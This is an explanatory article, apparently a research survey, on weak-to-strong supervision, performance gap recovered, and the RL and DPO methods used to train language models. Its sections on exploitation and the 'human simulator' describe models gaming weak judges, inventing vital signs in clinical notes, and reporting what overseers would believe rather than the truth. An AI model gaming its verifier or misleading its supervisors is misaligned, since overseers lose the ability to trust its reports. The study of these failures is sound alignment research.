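# Weak-to-strong supervision in reasoning, reinforcement learning and agent training

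## The weak-to-strong experiment and what it left untested

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable AI model on labels, scores or examples from a less capable one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Developers now shape language models largely by having people compare or grade a model's answers, then training the model to give more answers like the well-graded ones. That works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which human reviewers could not reliably check for safety or even for whether it does what the user wanted.

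No superhuman model existed to experiment on in 2023, so the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They then measured how much of the large model's ability the small model's supervision elicited.

### Three training runs

For each task, Burns and colleagues started with a small pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned it on correct labels. Supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning for short, continues a model's training on inputs paired with target outputs to make those outputs more likely. The fine-tuned small model is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on unseen questions is the weak performance.

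The weak supervisor then labelled a fresh set of questions, with some errors, and the team fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the benchmark for what the large model can do on the task.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues call a supervisor "GPT-2-level" when it is a small model from this family at about GPT-2's level, not GPT-2 itself.

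The student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's answers, including the errors, so it is not obvious that it can outperform the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fit those answers perfectly would be exactly as good as the supervisor. The student, a larger model, might still do better because of what it learned in pretraining. If it can already tell a correct science answer from a wrong one, the weak labels only need to indicate which task is wanted, and the student may rely on its own better understanding of the task where the labels are wrong.

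### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student trained on weak labels reaches 70%. The student has covered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if its labels had been correct. If the student had reached only 55%, PGR would be −0.25, meaning the more capable model did worse than its weak supervisor after training on the weak labels.

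PGR values above 1 also occur, because the ceiling comes from one training run on one set of correct answers, and a different training set can do better. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on worked maths solutions. They kept the weak model's solutions to questions it answered consistently and had the partly trained student solve the rest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the weak supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6% and the student reached 21.8%, for a PGR of 127%. The test had 500 problems, so the student beat the ceiling by eleven of them. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only eight points, a few questions can change PGR substantially, so the raw accuracies are worth checking before relying on the ratio.

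PGR compares the student with its supervisor, but it also doesn't measure what the strong model could have done without one. The theoretical paper *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a measure for this, the outperforming ratio, which divides the avoidable error of a strong model trained on a small set of correct labels by that of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below 1, training the strong model directly on the few correct labels would have worked better.

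### Results on language tasks and chess

Burns and colleagues turned 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes/no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Students almost always beat their supervisors. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is the encouraging trend, because AI models are getting larger.

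For the widest gap, the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student, plain fine-tuning recovered a median of only about 25%. The team raised this to nearly 80% with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training pushes down, and in plain fine-tuning it measures how far the student's prediction lies from the weak label. The modified version is

loss = (1 − α) × distance from the weak label + α × distance from the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

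where the distance is cross-entropy, the usual measure for predicted probabilities, and α grows early in training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students. Say the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 20%. With α at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, and the student keeps most of its disagreement.

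The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for the smaller students. It also depends on the yes/no format. The cut-off for rounding moves with each batch so that exactly half the examples count as "yes", which builds in the knowledge that half the answers are correct. Burns and colleagues note that this is practical only for classification with few classes. The best-known claim from the work also comes from the language tasks with the confidence loss. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reported using a GPT-2-level model to elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities, reaching close to GPT-3.5-level performance.

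Weak supervision worked less well on chess puzzles. The model read the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to produce the best next move, and the weak labels were the moves the supervisor would have played. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with a supervisor only somewhat smaller than the student. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors performed worse than the same model without fine-tuning, which had already seen games by fairly strong players in pretraining.

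Burns and colleagues partly fixed this with bootstrapping, in which the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one, which supervises the final student. Bootstrapping helped clearly on chess, a little on the language tasks, and not at all in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Chess was the only one of the three settings in which the student had to produce an answer, a single move, instead of rating one it was given. One game provides little evidence about generated answers in general. The most favourable results, the ones people usually cite, come from rating given answers, which is the format least like the way developers now train reasoning models.

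### Two ways in which the analogy may flatter the results

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their setup and the real problem, both of which could make their numbers too optimistic.

One difference between the experiment and the future case is imitation saliency. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, mistakes included, so it could easily copy its human supervisor. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting the outputs of small models, and this may be part of why they avoided copying the small models' errors. When the team wrote the weak label into every prompt, so that copying took no skill, average PGR under plain fine-tuning dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

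The other limitation is pretraining leakage. The large models had read text by people who were good at the tasks, and their pretraining data very likely included some form of simple science questions like those in the test sets. Weak labels therefore had to bring out something the model had already seen people do. Superhuman ability would not be in the training text. A model might acquire it through reinforcement learning or other training in which it never sees anyone perform the task, which could make the ability harder to bring out.

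The team checked for leakage in one experiment, which used images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised DINO, a newer vision model whose pretraining had included no classification labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the ceiling was 74.9% and the student reached 64.2%, a PGR of about 42%. So students can outperform supervisors without leakage, at least in image classification.

### Training on preferences and scores

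Supervised fine-tuning requires a finished answer for the model to reproduce, but much current training requires only a judgement on answers the model wrote itself. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as widely adopted for language models, with the judgement coming from either human feedback or rewards that a program can verify.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question. Each answer receives a score. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

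A verifier is anything that checks an answer and returns a score or a verdict, such as a suite of software tests, a program that compares a final number with the known solution, or another model. A judge is a verifier of a particular kind, a language model that a developer asks to grade the answer. A reward model is a network that has learned to give answers a numerical score, usually from many pairs in which somebody marked the better answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to fit one, the Bradley-Terry model:

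probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded preferences. A second stage of training then adjusts the policy to maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

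A common algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and whose popularity *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) puts down to its efficiency and to the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO judges each answer against the others in its group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

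If the verifier accepts two of four answers (score 1) and rejects the other two (score 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted answers get +1 and the rejected ones −1. The update makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, within a cap on how far one update can move the model. If all four had the same score, there would be nothing to learn, so *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

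*DeepSeekMath* used a reward model to score 64 sampled answers per question. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) takes its scores from a rule-based verifier. Both apply the same arithmetic to the scores, whether or not the scores are right. If one of the two accepted answers above is wrong, it gets the same +1 as the correct one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without the separate reward model and without the loop. It starts from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, and minimises

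−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Put in words, training makes w likelier and l less likely relative to the starting model, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

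A weak model can act as the supervisor in any of these methods. It can write the solutions for fine-tuning, choose the better answer in each pair, or give the scores in the loop.

### What changes outside classification

A reward model is built to train another model, but Burns and colleagues wrote that "we do not study the RL step" and took the reward model's accuracy as the goal. Their list of future work includes extending the results to "complicated generative tasks" and testing whether a reward model trained on weak labels holds up when a policy optimises against it. Their wider plan for aligning superhuman models assumes that whatever weak supervision elicits will be robust enough to optimise against, can be made so, or will need only a little optimisation. Four features of current training make these gaps matter.

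In reasoning tasks, the output is a long sequence rather than a yes/no label that is either right or wrong. A worked maths solution can run to hundreds of words, and it can reach the right number through a faulty step or go wrong in its last line after a page of sound reasoning. A student trained on such solutions learns the supervisor's methods and habits as well as its conclusions. The confidence loss has no obvious counterpart here, because there are no two classes to balance and no simple way to round a page of reasoning to "yes" or "no".

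Supervision is often a score that rates the student's attempt without showing it a better one. This may help a weak supervisor, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and the student is not trained on the supervisor's own poor attempts. But the student can learn little from scores when all its attempts are bad. With scores, the harm from a supervisor's mistakes depends on which of the student's answers it wrongly accepts or rejects.

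In reinforcement learning, the student also produces the data on which the supervisor scores it, so every update changes which answers the supervisor sees next. The chess labels in the 2023 experiments stayed the same however the student changed. A judge could be 99% accurate at the start because it errs on only one kind of answer, which it wrongly accepts and which makes up 1% of the student's answers. Training rewards that kind, so the student writes more of it, and once it makes up half of all answers the same judge is right only half the time. The proxy reward, the score used in training, then no longer tracks the true reward, the quality it was meant to measure. *DeepSeekMath* anticipates a milder version of this problem, in which an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise an improved policy. Its iterative variant of GRPO therefore keeps retraining the reward model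 on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

The supervisor may also see only part of the student's work. In the 2023 experiments, it read the same question as the student, and its errors came from lack of ability. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, might search the web, edit files and run programs before it reports back. The full record of its actions and what it observed in return is its trajectory. A supervisor may get only the closing report or a screenshot of the result, a limitation researchers call partial observability. It can then misjudge work that it would have judged correctly from the whole trajectory. The student, which has seen every step, can do better or worse than the supervisor believes for reasons unrelated to which of them is more capable.

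## Imitating a supervisor's errors and exploiting them

A weak supervisor's mistakes can harm a student in two ways, depending on the training method. A student trained on fixed labels may learn to reproduce their mistakes, which is called imitation. A student trained on scores for its own answers may shift towards answers that the supervisor wrongly scores highly, which is called exploitation. Imitation leaves an error about as common as it was in the labels, whereas exploitation can turn a one-in-a-hundred error into the student's usual answer.

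### Copying fixed labels

Under plain fine-tuning, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would only match its supervisor, for a PGR of 0. That is a poor result, but longer training would not make it worse. If the supervisor mislabels 20% of questions, a perfect copy gets about 20% of similar questions wrong.

Burns and colleagues found that their students drifted towards copying their supervisors. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. These students overfitted by learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors, which carried over to new questions, rather than by memorising repeated examples, since they had seen each example at most once.

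To measure how much this lowered accuracy, the team picked the point in training where accuracy against correct labels was highest. Stopping there raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this "cheating", because anyone who had the correct labels would not need a weak supervisor. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels is legitimate, but on the language tasks it gave a PGR about 10 points lower than cheating did.

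The team also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

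In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and were trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This would ease the concern about imitation if it also held for human supervisors, but future models may predict human errors much more easily.

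At the same error rate, a supervisor does more harm if its errors are predictable than if they are random. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on science questions, using features from a mid-sized language model. In one version, the supervisor saw only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student barely improved on it. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that supervisor. The student then became far more accurate than its labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out.

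### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a form of imitation that can occur even with perfect labels. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Developers then train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

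Two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator answers using what the prediction model has worked out about the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that answer. If the labellers make any mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistake. If they make none, the two reporters have the same training loss, so training doesn't favour the direct translator. When a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks right on camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

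The 20% bound above therefore holds only for questions like those in training. On questions that are too hard for the supervisor, a perfect copy of its judgement could be wrong nearly every time. Christiano and colleagues present the human simulator as a counterexample that a training method must rule out, not as a measured tendency of existing models. The results on larger students suggest that simulating the supervisor was not the main outcome in the 2023 experiments.

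### How a rare error takes over

A student trained on the supervisor's scores can exploit the supervisor's mistakes without being able to predict them, because it only has to produce an answer that the supervisor overrates. A formula for the target policy of training shows how common that answer can become.

As in the DPO formula, π₀ stands for the starting policy and π for the policy in training. The usual measure of how far π has drifted from π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

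KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all answers of π(answer) × ln[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

It is 0 when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. The training objective is then

average weak score − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the optimisation strength. A large β makes the penalty small, so the policy follows the score more closely. (The β in the DPO formula is the reciprocal of this one, so a large value there holds the model close to its start.)

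To find the best policy, take two answers, A and B, and move a tiny amount of probability from A to B. The average score changes in proportion to score(B) − score(A). The penalty changes in proportion to (1/β) × (ln[π(B)/π₀(B)] − ln[π(A)/π₀(A)]). At the best policy no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal for every pair. Rearranging gives

π(B)/π(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) × exp(β × [score(B) − score(A)])

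and therefore

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(β × score(answer))

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is called exponential tilting. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that this is the only best policy, by showing that the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the tilted policy. The same form appears in physics as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

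At β = 0 the formula returns the starting policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as β grows without limit, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer the starting policy could produce.

Now suppose a student gives three types of answer to a question. Correct answers make up 60% of its output, and the weak supervisor scores them 0.9. Obviously wrong answers make up 39% and score 0.1. The last 1% are wrong but plausible, and the supervisor gives them 1.0. The formula produces the following policies:

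| β | Correct | Obviously wrong | Plausible but wrong | Average weak score | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 96% | under 0.1% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 52% | under 0.1% | 48% | 0.95 | 1.77 |
| 60 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% | 0.99 | 3.69 |

Accuracy rises at first because the supervisor scores correct answers 0.8 higher than obviously wrong ones, so even a small β removes most of the obvious mistakes. It scores plausible wrong answers 0.1 higher than correct ones, a gap that has little effect until β is large. By β = 10 almost no obvious mistakes are left, and the score can rise further only if plausible wrong answers replace correct ones. The weak score rises all the way down the table, so the decline in accuracy doesn't show up in that column.

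Rarity gives less protection than one might expect. The plausible wrong answers overtake the correct ones when

β = ln(share of correct answers / share of plausible wrong answers) / difference in score

which here is ln(60)/0.1, or about 41. If the plausible wrong answers had started ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the crossing point would move only to about 64. Halving the supervisor's error in score, from 0.1 to 0.05, would move it to about 82. The starting share enters through a logarithm, while the size of the error enters directly.

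The result also depends on the verifier scoring a wrong answer higher than the correct one. If the verifier outputs only 1 or 0 and accepts plausible wrong answers as well as correct ones, tilting leaves the ratio of correct to wrong at 60 to 1, and accuracy levels off at about 98%. On a hard question, where a student might start with 1% correct answers and 10% plausible wrong ones, the same verifier leads to a policy that is wrong ten times out of eleven, even though the verifier accepts every answer.

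### How well the formula describes real training

Training algorithms approach the tilted policy by sampling answers and updating on them rather than computing it directly, so they can reinforce a wrong answer only if the policy produces it. Some evidence suggests that the formula is still a useful guide. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that, in its setting, changing the strength of the KL penalty had the same effect as training without a penalty and letting the policy drift further. By that result, a longer training run behaves like a larger β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared tilting with best-of-N selection, which draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and found that the gain in true quality grew with the number of preference comparisons according to the same law for both methods.

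Dandapanthula and colleagues applied the formula to a real model's probabilities. They asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and let it choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time. Their judge was the same model with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Tilting towards that judge with β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. They did not train a model, and they deliberately built the flaw into the judge, so the experiment shows how much a known error can grow, not how often judges have such errors.

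The same team also ran a training experiment in which a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations and a somewhat larger model judged how complete the notes were. The judge's criteria rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, and the judge gave credit for plausible values that nobody had mentioned. The team had another model revise the criteria using eight notes sampled from the starting policy, then trained the small model against the revised judge with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. The judge's completeness score also rose, while quality as rated by a much stronger language model, not a physician, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The judge was larger than the model it supervised, so this can happen even when the supervisor is not weaker than its student.

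The KL penalty protects true quality only against some kinds of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme mistakes are vanishingly rare, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme mistakes are rare but still frequent enough to matter, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the starting model.

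For example, suppose one answer in a million gets a mistaken score of one million. A policy that gives that answer 0.1% of the time adds about 1,000 to its average score, while its KL divergence from the original policy stays below 0.01. The other 99.9% of its answers are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so they present such exploitation as a risk for future sources of reward. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 cannot make errors this large, but the table above shows that a limited scale does not help when a wrong answer gets the top score.

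### Whether more capable students exploit more

The finding that larger students copy fewer errors does not imply that stronger models are safer to train on weak scores. It concerns how hard it is to predict another model's mistakes, and a policy can exploit mistakes without predicting them. A more capable policy may find more of the supervisor's errors, because it can write a wider range of answers and make the wrong ones more convincing. This is a hypothesis, and the formula allows for the opposite, because a more capable policy also starts with a larger share of correct answers, which raises the β at which errors take over.

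The available evidence leans against the hypothesis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found about the same amount of over-optimisation in larger and smaller policies trained against the same reward model. Over-optimisation means that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. One explanation the paper offers is that a larger policy only supplies a better starting point, which would change π₀ in the formula but not the score. Both studies of policy size that bear on the question, this one and the DPO experiments below, used reward models or preferences over ordinary text, where there may be fewer ways to fool the supervisor than in long reasoning or agent work.

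A direct test would train students of several sizes against the same weak verifier and compare their true accuracy at equal KL distance from their starting points. If the hypothesis is correct, accuracy should peak earlier, or fall further, for the more capable students. Experiments on reinforcement learning with weak judges come closest to this design.

### Where each training method falls

Fine-tuning on a weak model's labels, worked solutions or action sequences risks teaching the strong model to imitate the supervisor's errors, because the supervisor fixes the targets in advance. Reinforcement learning against a weak judge, reward model or test suite risks teaching the strong model to exploit the supervisor's errors. Search that uses a weak verifier to pick the best of many answers also risks exploiting errors, even though it involves no training.

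Many systems both imitate a supervisor's errors and exploit them. Training a reward model on weak preference labels is an imitation problem, and the model's errors are limited by those in the labels. Training a policy against that reward model then rewards the policy for exploiting the same errors. Similarly, a human simulator, which is a reporter that copies human beliefs, does no damage by itself, but an AI that chooses plans by the reporter's answers would favour plans that fool people.

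DPO on weak preferences is a mixed case within a single step. Because its answer pairs are fixed, the supervisor never scores the student's new answers, and in that respect it resembles fine-tuning. But its loss comes from the tilting formula, solved for the score:

score(answer) = (1/β) × ln[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] + a constant

Fitting the policy to the preferences also fits an implicit reward model, for which the policy is already optimal. Any error in that model's scores therefore directly affects what the student writes.

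Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. Quality rose with KL distance and then dropped, often peaking a quarter of the way through the first epoch when penalties were weak. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was less prone to this, which again counts against the idea that capable students exploit more. The preferences came from people, not a weak model, so the experiment tests these training methods rather than weak supervision.

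Rafailov and colleagues also explain how a fixed dataset can still mislead a student. For example, a question might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset might contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the student treats A and B equally. A student can do this by splitting its answers evenly between them, or by always answering C, which appears in neither comparison. Noisy weak supervisors produce contradictions of this kind. In the summarisation experiments, the DPO-trained model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. This accuracy, which Burns and colleagues used to evaluate their reward models, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a student's answers after DPO.

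## Training on a weak model's worked solutions

In reasoning tasks, the most direct form of weak supervision is a complete worked solution. The weak model writes its steps and final answer, and the strong student fine-tunes on that text. The set-up assumes that the questions have no answer key, so researchers cannot remove incorrect solutions before training.

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) tried this with models that are now several generations old. Their student was Meta's Llama2-70b, with 70 billion parameters, and the smallest of their three weak supervisors was Google's Gemma-2b, with two billion. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. The researchers first trained the weak model on correct solutions to half of the training questions. They then gave the student the other half, 7,000 questions for GSM8K and 6,000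 for MATH, without solutions or answers.

### From weak solutions to preference pairs

The naive method is to fine-tune the student on everything the weak model writes. On GSM8K, Gemma-2b answered 25.2% of the test questions correctly, and Llama2-70b reached only 29.0% after training on Gemma-2b's solutions. Judging by the paper's figures for performance gap recovered (PGR), Llama2-70b would have reached about 72% with correct solutions, so naive fine-tuning recovered about 8% of the gap between 25.2% and 72%.

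Yang and colleagues then had the student solve all the training questions itself. They put four randomly chosen weak solutions in its prompt as examples, using in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They kept a question only if the weak model's solution and the student's reached the same final answer. They fine-tuned one copy of the student on the weak solutions that passed this filter, another on the student's own, and a third on both. For GSM8K they ran a second round, in which the fine-tuned copies wrote the solutions to compare.

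The last step was preference training with DPO. The student copy trained on both sets wrote ten answers to each question. If at least six reached the same result, the team treated that result as correct; otherwise they dropped the question. When the weak model had reached the same result, its solution became the preferred answer, and one of the student's solutions with a different result became the rejected one. When it hadn't, its solution became the rejected answer, and one of the student's majority solutions became the preferred one. In one example, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice that number. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15, while the student mostly answered 25, so training on the pair discourages the student from making that mistake.

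The results on GSM8K, with Gemma-2b as the supervisor, were as follows.

| What Llama2-70b worked from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An instruction to think step by step, no examples | 18.35% |
| Four weak solutions in the prompt, no training | 56.48% |
| Fine-tuning on all weak solutions | 29.04% |
| Fine-tuning on weak solutions that passed the filter | 42.91% |
| Fine-tuning on all of its own solutions | 58.61% |
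| Fine-tuning on its own solutions that passed the filter | 59.21% |
| Its own solutions, second round | 60.12% |
| Both sets of solutions, second round | 56.03% |
| DPO, starting from the 56.03% model | 64.52% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | about 72% |

The DPO-trained model therefore scored 8.5 points higher than the model it started from, but only 4.4 points higher than the best fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues chose the weaker starting point because its answers were more varied. At least one of its ten attempts was correct on 85% of the test questions, compared with 80% for the model that scored 60.12%.

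The gains were much smaller on MATH. The naively trained student scored 10.0%, below its supervisor Gemma-2b at 11.6%. On the 500-problem test, that shortfall is eight problems, and the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling was about 31 problems. DPO lowered accuracy with all three supervisors, from 14.2% to 11.6% in Gemma-2b's case. ORPO, a variant that also trains directly on the preferred answer, raised the Gemma-2b student's accuracy to 16.0%.

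Yang and colleagues also ran a version closer to the future case, with Llama3-8b-instruct supervising Llama3-70b on olympiad-level questions from the OlympicArena benchmark. The weak model scored 11.82%, naive fine-tuning 12.46% and the full method 15.65%, which are 37, 39 and 49 correct answers out of 313. The full method's ten-question advantage over naive fine-tuning is about the size of the chance variation between two such scores.

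### When agreement between two models is evidence

The agreement filter works because two models can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Let p be the weak model's accuracy, q the student's, and c the chance that two wrong answers to the same question happen to match. If the two models err independently, then

share of kept answers that are correct = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)c)

On GSM8K, the supervisor was right only about 25% of the time (p), and the student, with four examples in its prompt, about 56% of the time (q). Yang and colleagues found that 88% of the kept answers were correct, which fits the formula if c is about 6%.

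The formula also predicts that the filter will do poorly when both models are usually wrong. If each is right only 10% of the time and c stays at 6%, just 17% of the kept answers are correct. On MATH both models were usually wrong, and with Llama2-7b as the supervisor 46% of the kept answers were correct. With Gemma-2b the filter kept only 448 of 6,000 questions, so the team added randomly chosen questions on which the models disagreed. The filter also relies on the two models being independent. If they misread a question in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the filter will keep it.

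Wrong answers also match more often when there are few possible answers. With the GSM8K accuracies and a c of one third, as in a four-option question where wrong choices are random, the share of correct answers falls from 88% to 57%. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested agreement between two weak models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge, and found that it helped some students and harmed others. The Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo2-13B scored 74.7% with randomly selected weak labels and 76.7% with labels that the two weak models agreed on. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell from 86.0% to 85.1%.

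Their own filter did better. It is a small network that uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. With it, OLMo2-13B reached 80.9% and Qwen3-14B 87.1%, almost exactly the scores of students trained on correct labels. The network must be trained on questions with known answers, though these can come from a different dataset in the same format. Yang and colleagues' filter needs no labels at that stage, but it fails on questions that both models usually get wrong, where labels would be most valuable.

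### How much the student already knew

Putting four Gemma-2b solutions in the prompt raised Llama2-70b's accuracy on GSM8K from 18% to 56%. This closed about two-thirds of the gap between Gemma-2b and the strong ceiling before any training on weak solutions. On average, only one of four random Gemma-2b solutions would be right, so the student is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from them. It more likely learned what kind of text to produce, which is a short chain of steps that ends in a number.

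PGR doesn't show this because it measures from the weak model's score. With the four examples, the student's own score was about 15 points below the ceiling. The best fine-tuned model gained 3.6 of those points and the full method gained 8, or roughly half. The fine-tuning stage looks like a modest improvement on a good prompt.

The results from varying the source of the solutions support the same conclusion. When the student trained on its own solutions, the weak model's answers were used only in the agreement filter, which added 0.6 points. When it trained on the weak model's solutions, the filter added 14 points, but this made up for only part of the loss from using those solutions. The student still ended 16 points below the copy trained on its own unfiltered solutions.

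With a more carefully selected set of four examples, Llama2-70b scored 64.06% from prompting alone, almost the same as the full method with the original examples. Fine-tuning on filtered solutions written from the better prompt raised this to 64.75%. Yang and colleagues note that choosing good examples without an answer key is difficult, so real weak supervision could not be relied on to do this well. In preliminary tests with Llama3-70b, they found that examples in the prompt already brought out most of the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that fine-tuning added little or did harm. They therefore moved to OlympicArena, where Llama3-70b scored 8.63% with the four-example prompt, below the weak model.

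At the preference stage, the weak model seems to have contributed something the student lacked. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, pairs that included its solutions raised the student's accuracy from 62.62% to 66.19%, while pairs built entirely from the student's own answers lowered it to 62.40%. The weak model's mistakes were useful as examples of what to avoid, and the team identified them using the student's majority vote. That vote is a fair guide in mathematics because each problem has a fixed correct answer that a capable model often reaches. It would be a poor guide on a question the student consistently gets wrong, since DPO would then train the student to repeat its most common error.

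### Long solutions from small reasoning models

By 2025 the leading models worked through problems in much longer chains of reasoning, usually because developers had trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a larger model could learn to reason this way from a smaller model that already did. The paper appeared in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

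The weak supervisors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which other researchers had already trained on MATH problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Each supervisor wrote one solution of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every question in a MATH training set. The students, larger Qwen2.5 models that had not had this reinforcement learning, were fine-tuned on these solutions. Each student was then compared with the same model trained with GRPO.

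The team trained separately on all the solutions, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with a wrong one. Selecting by correctness requires an answer key, so only the unfiltered version matches the weak-to-strong problem. Accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test was as follows.

| Student | Supervisor | Supervisor alone | Student before | All solutions | Correct only | Student after GRPO |
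|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
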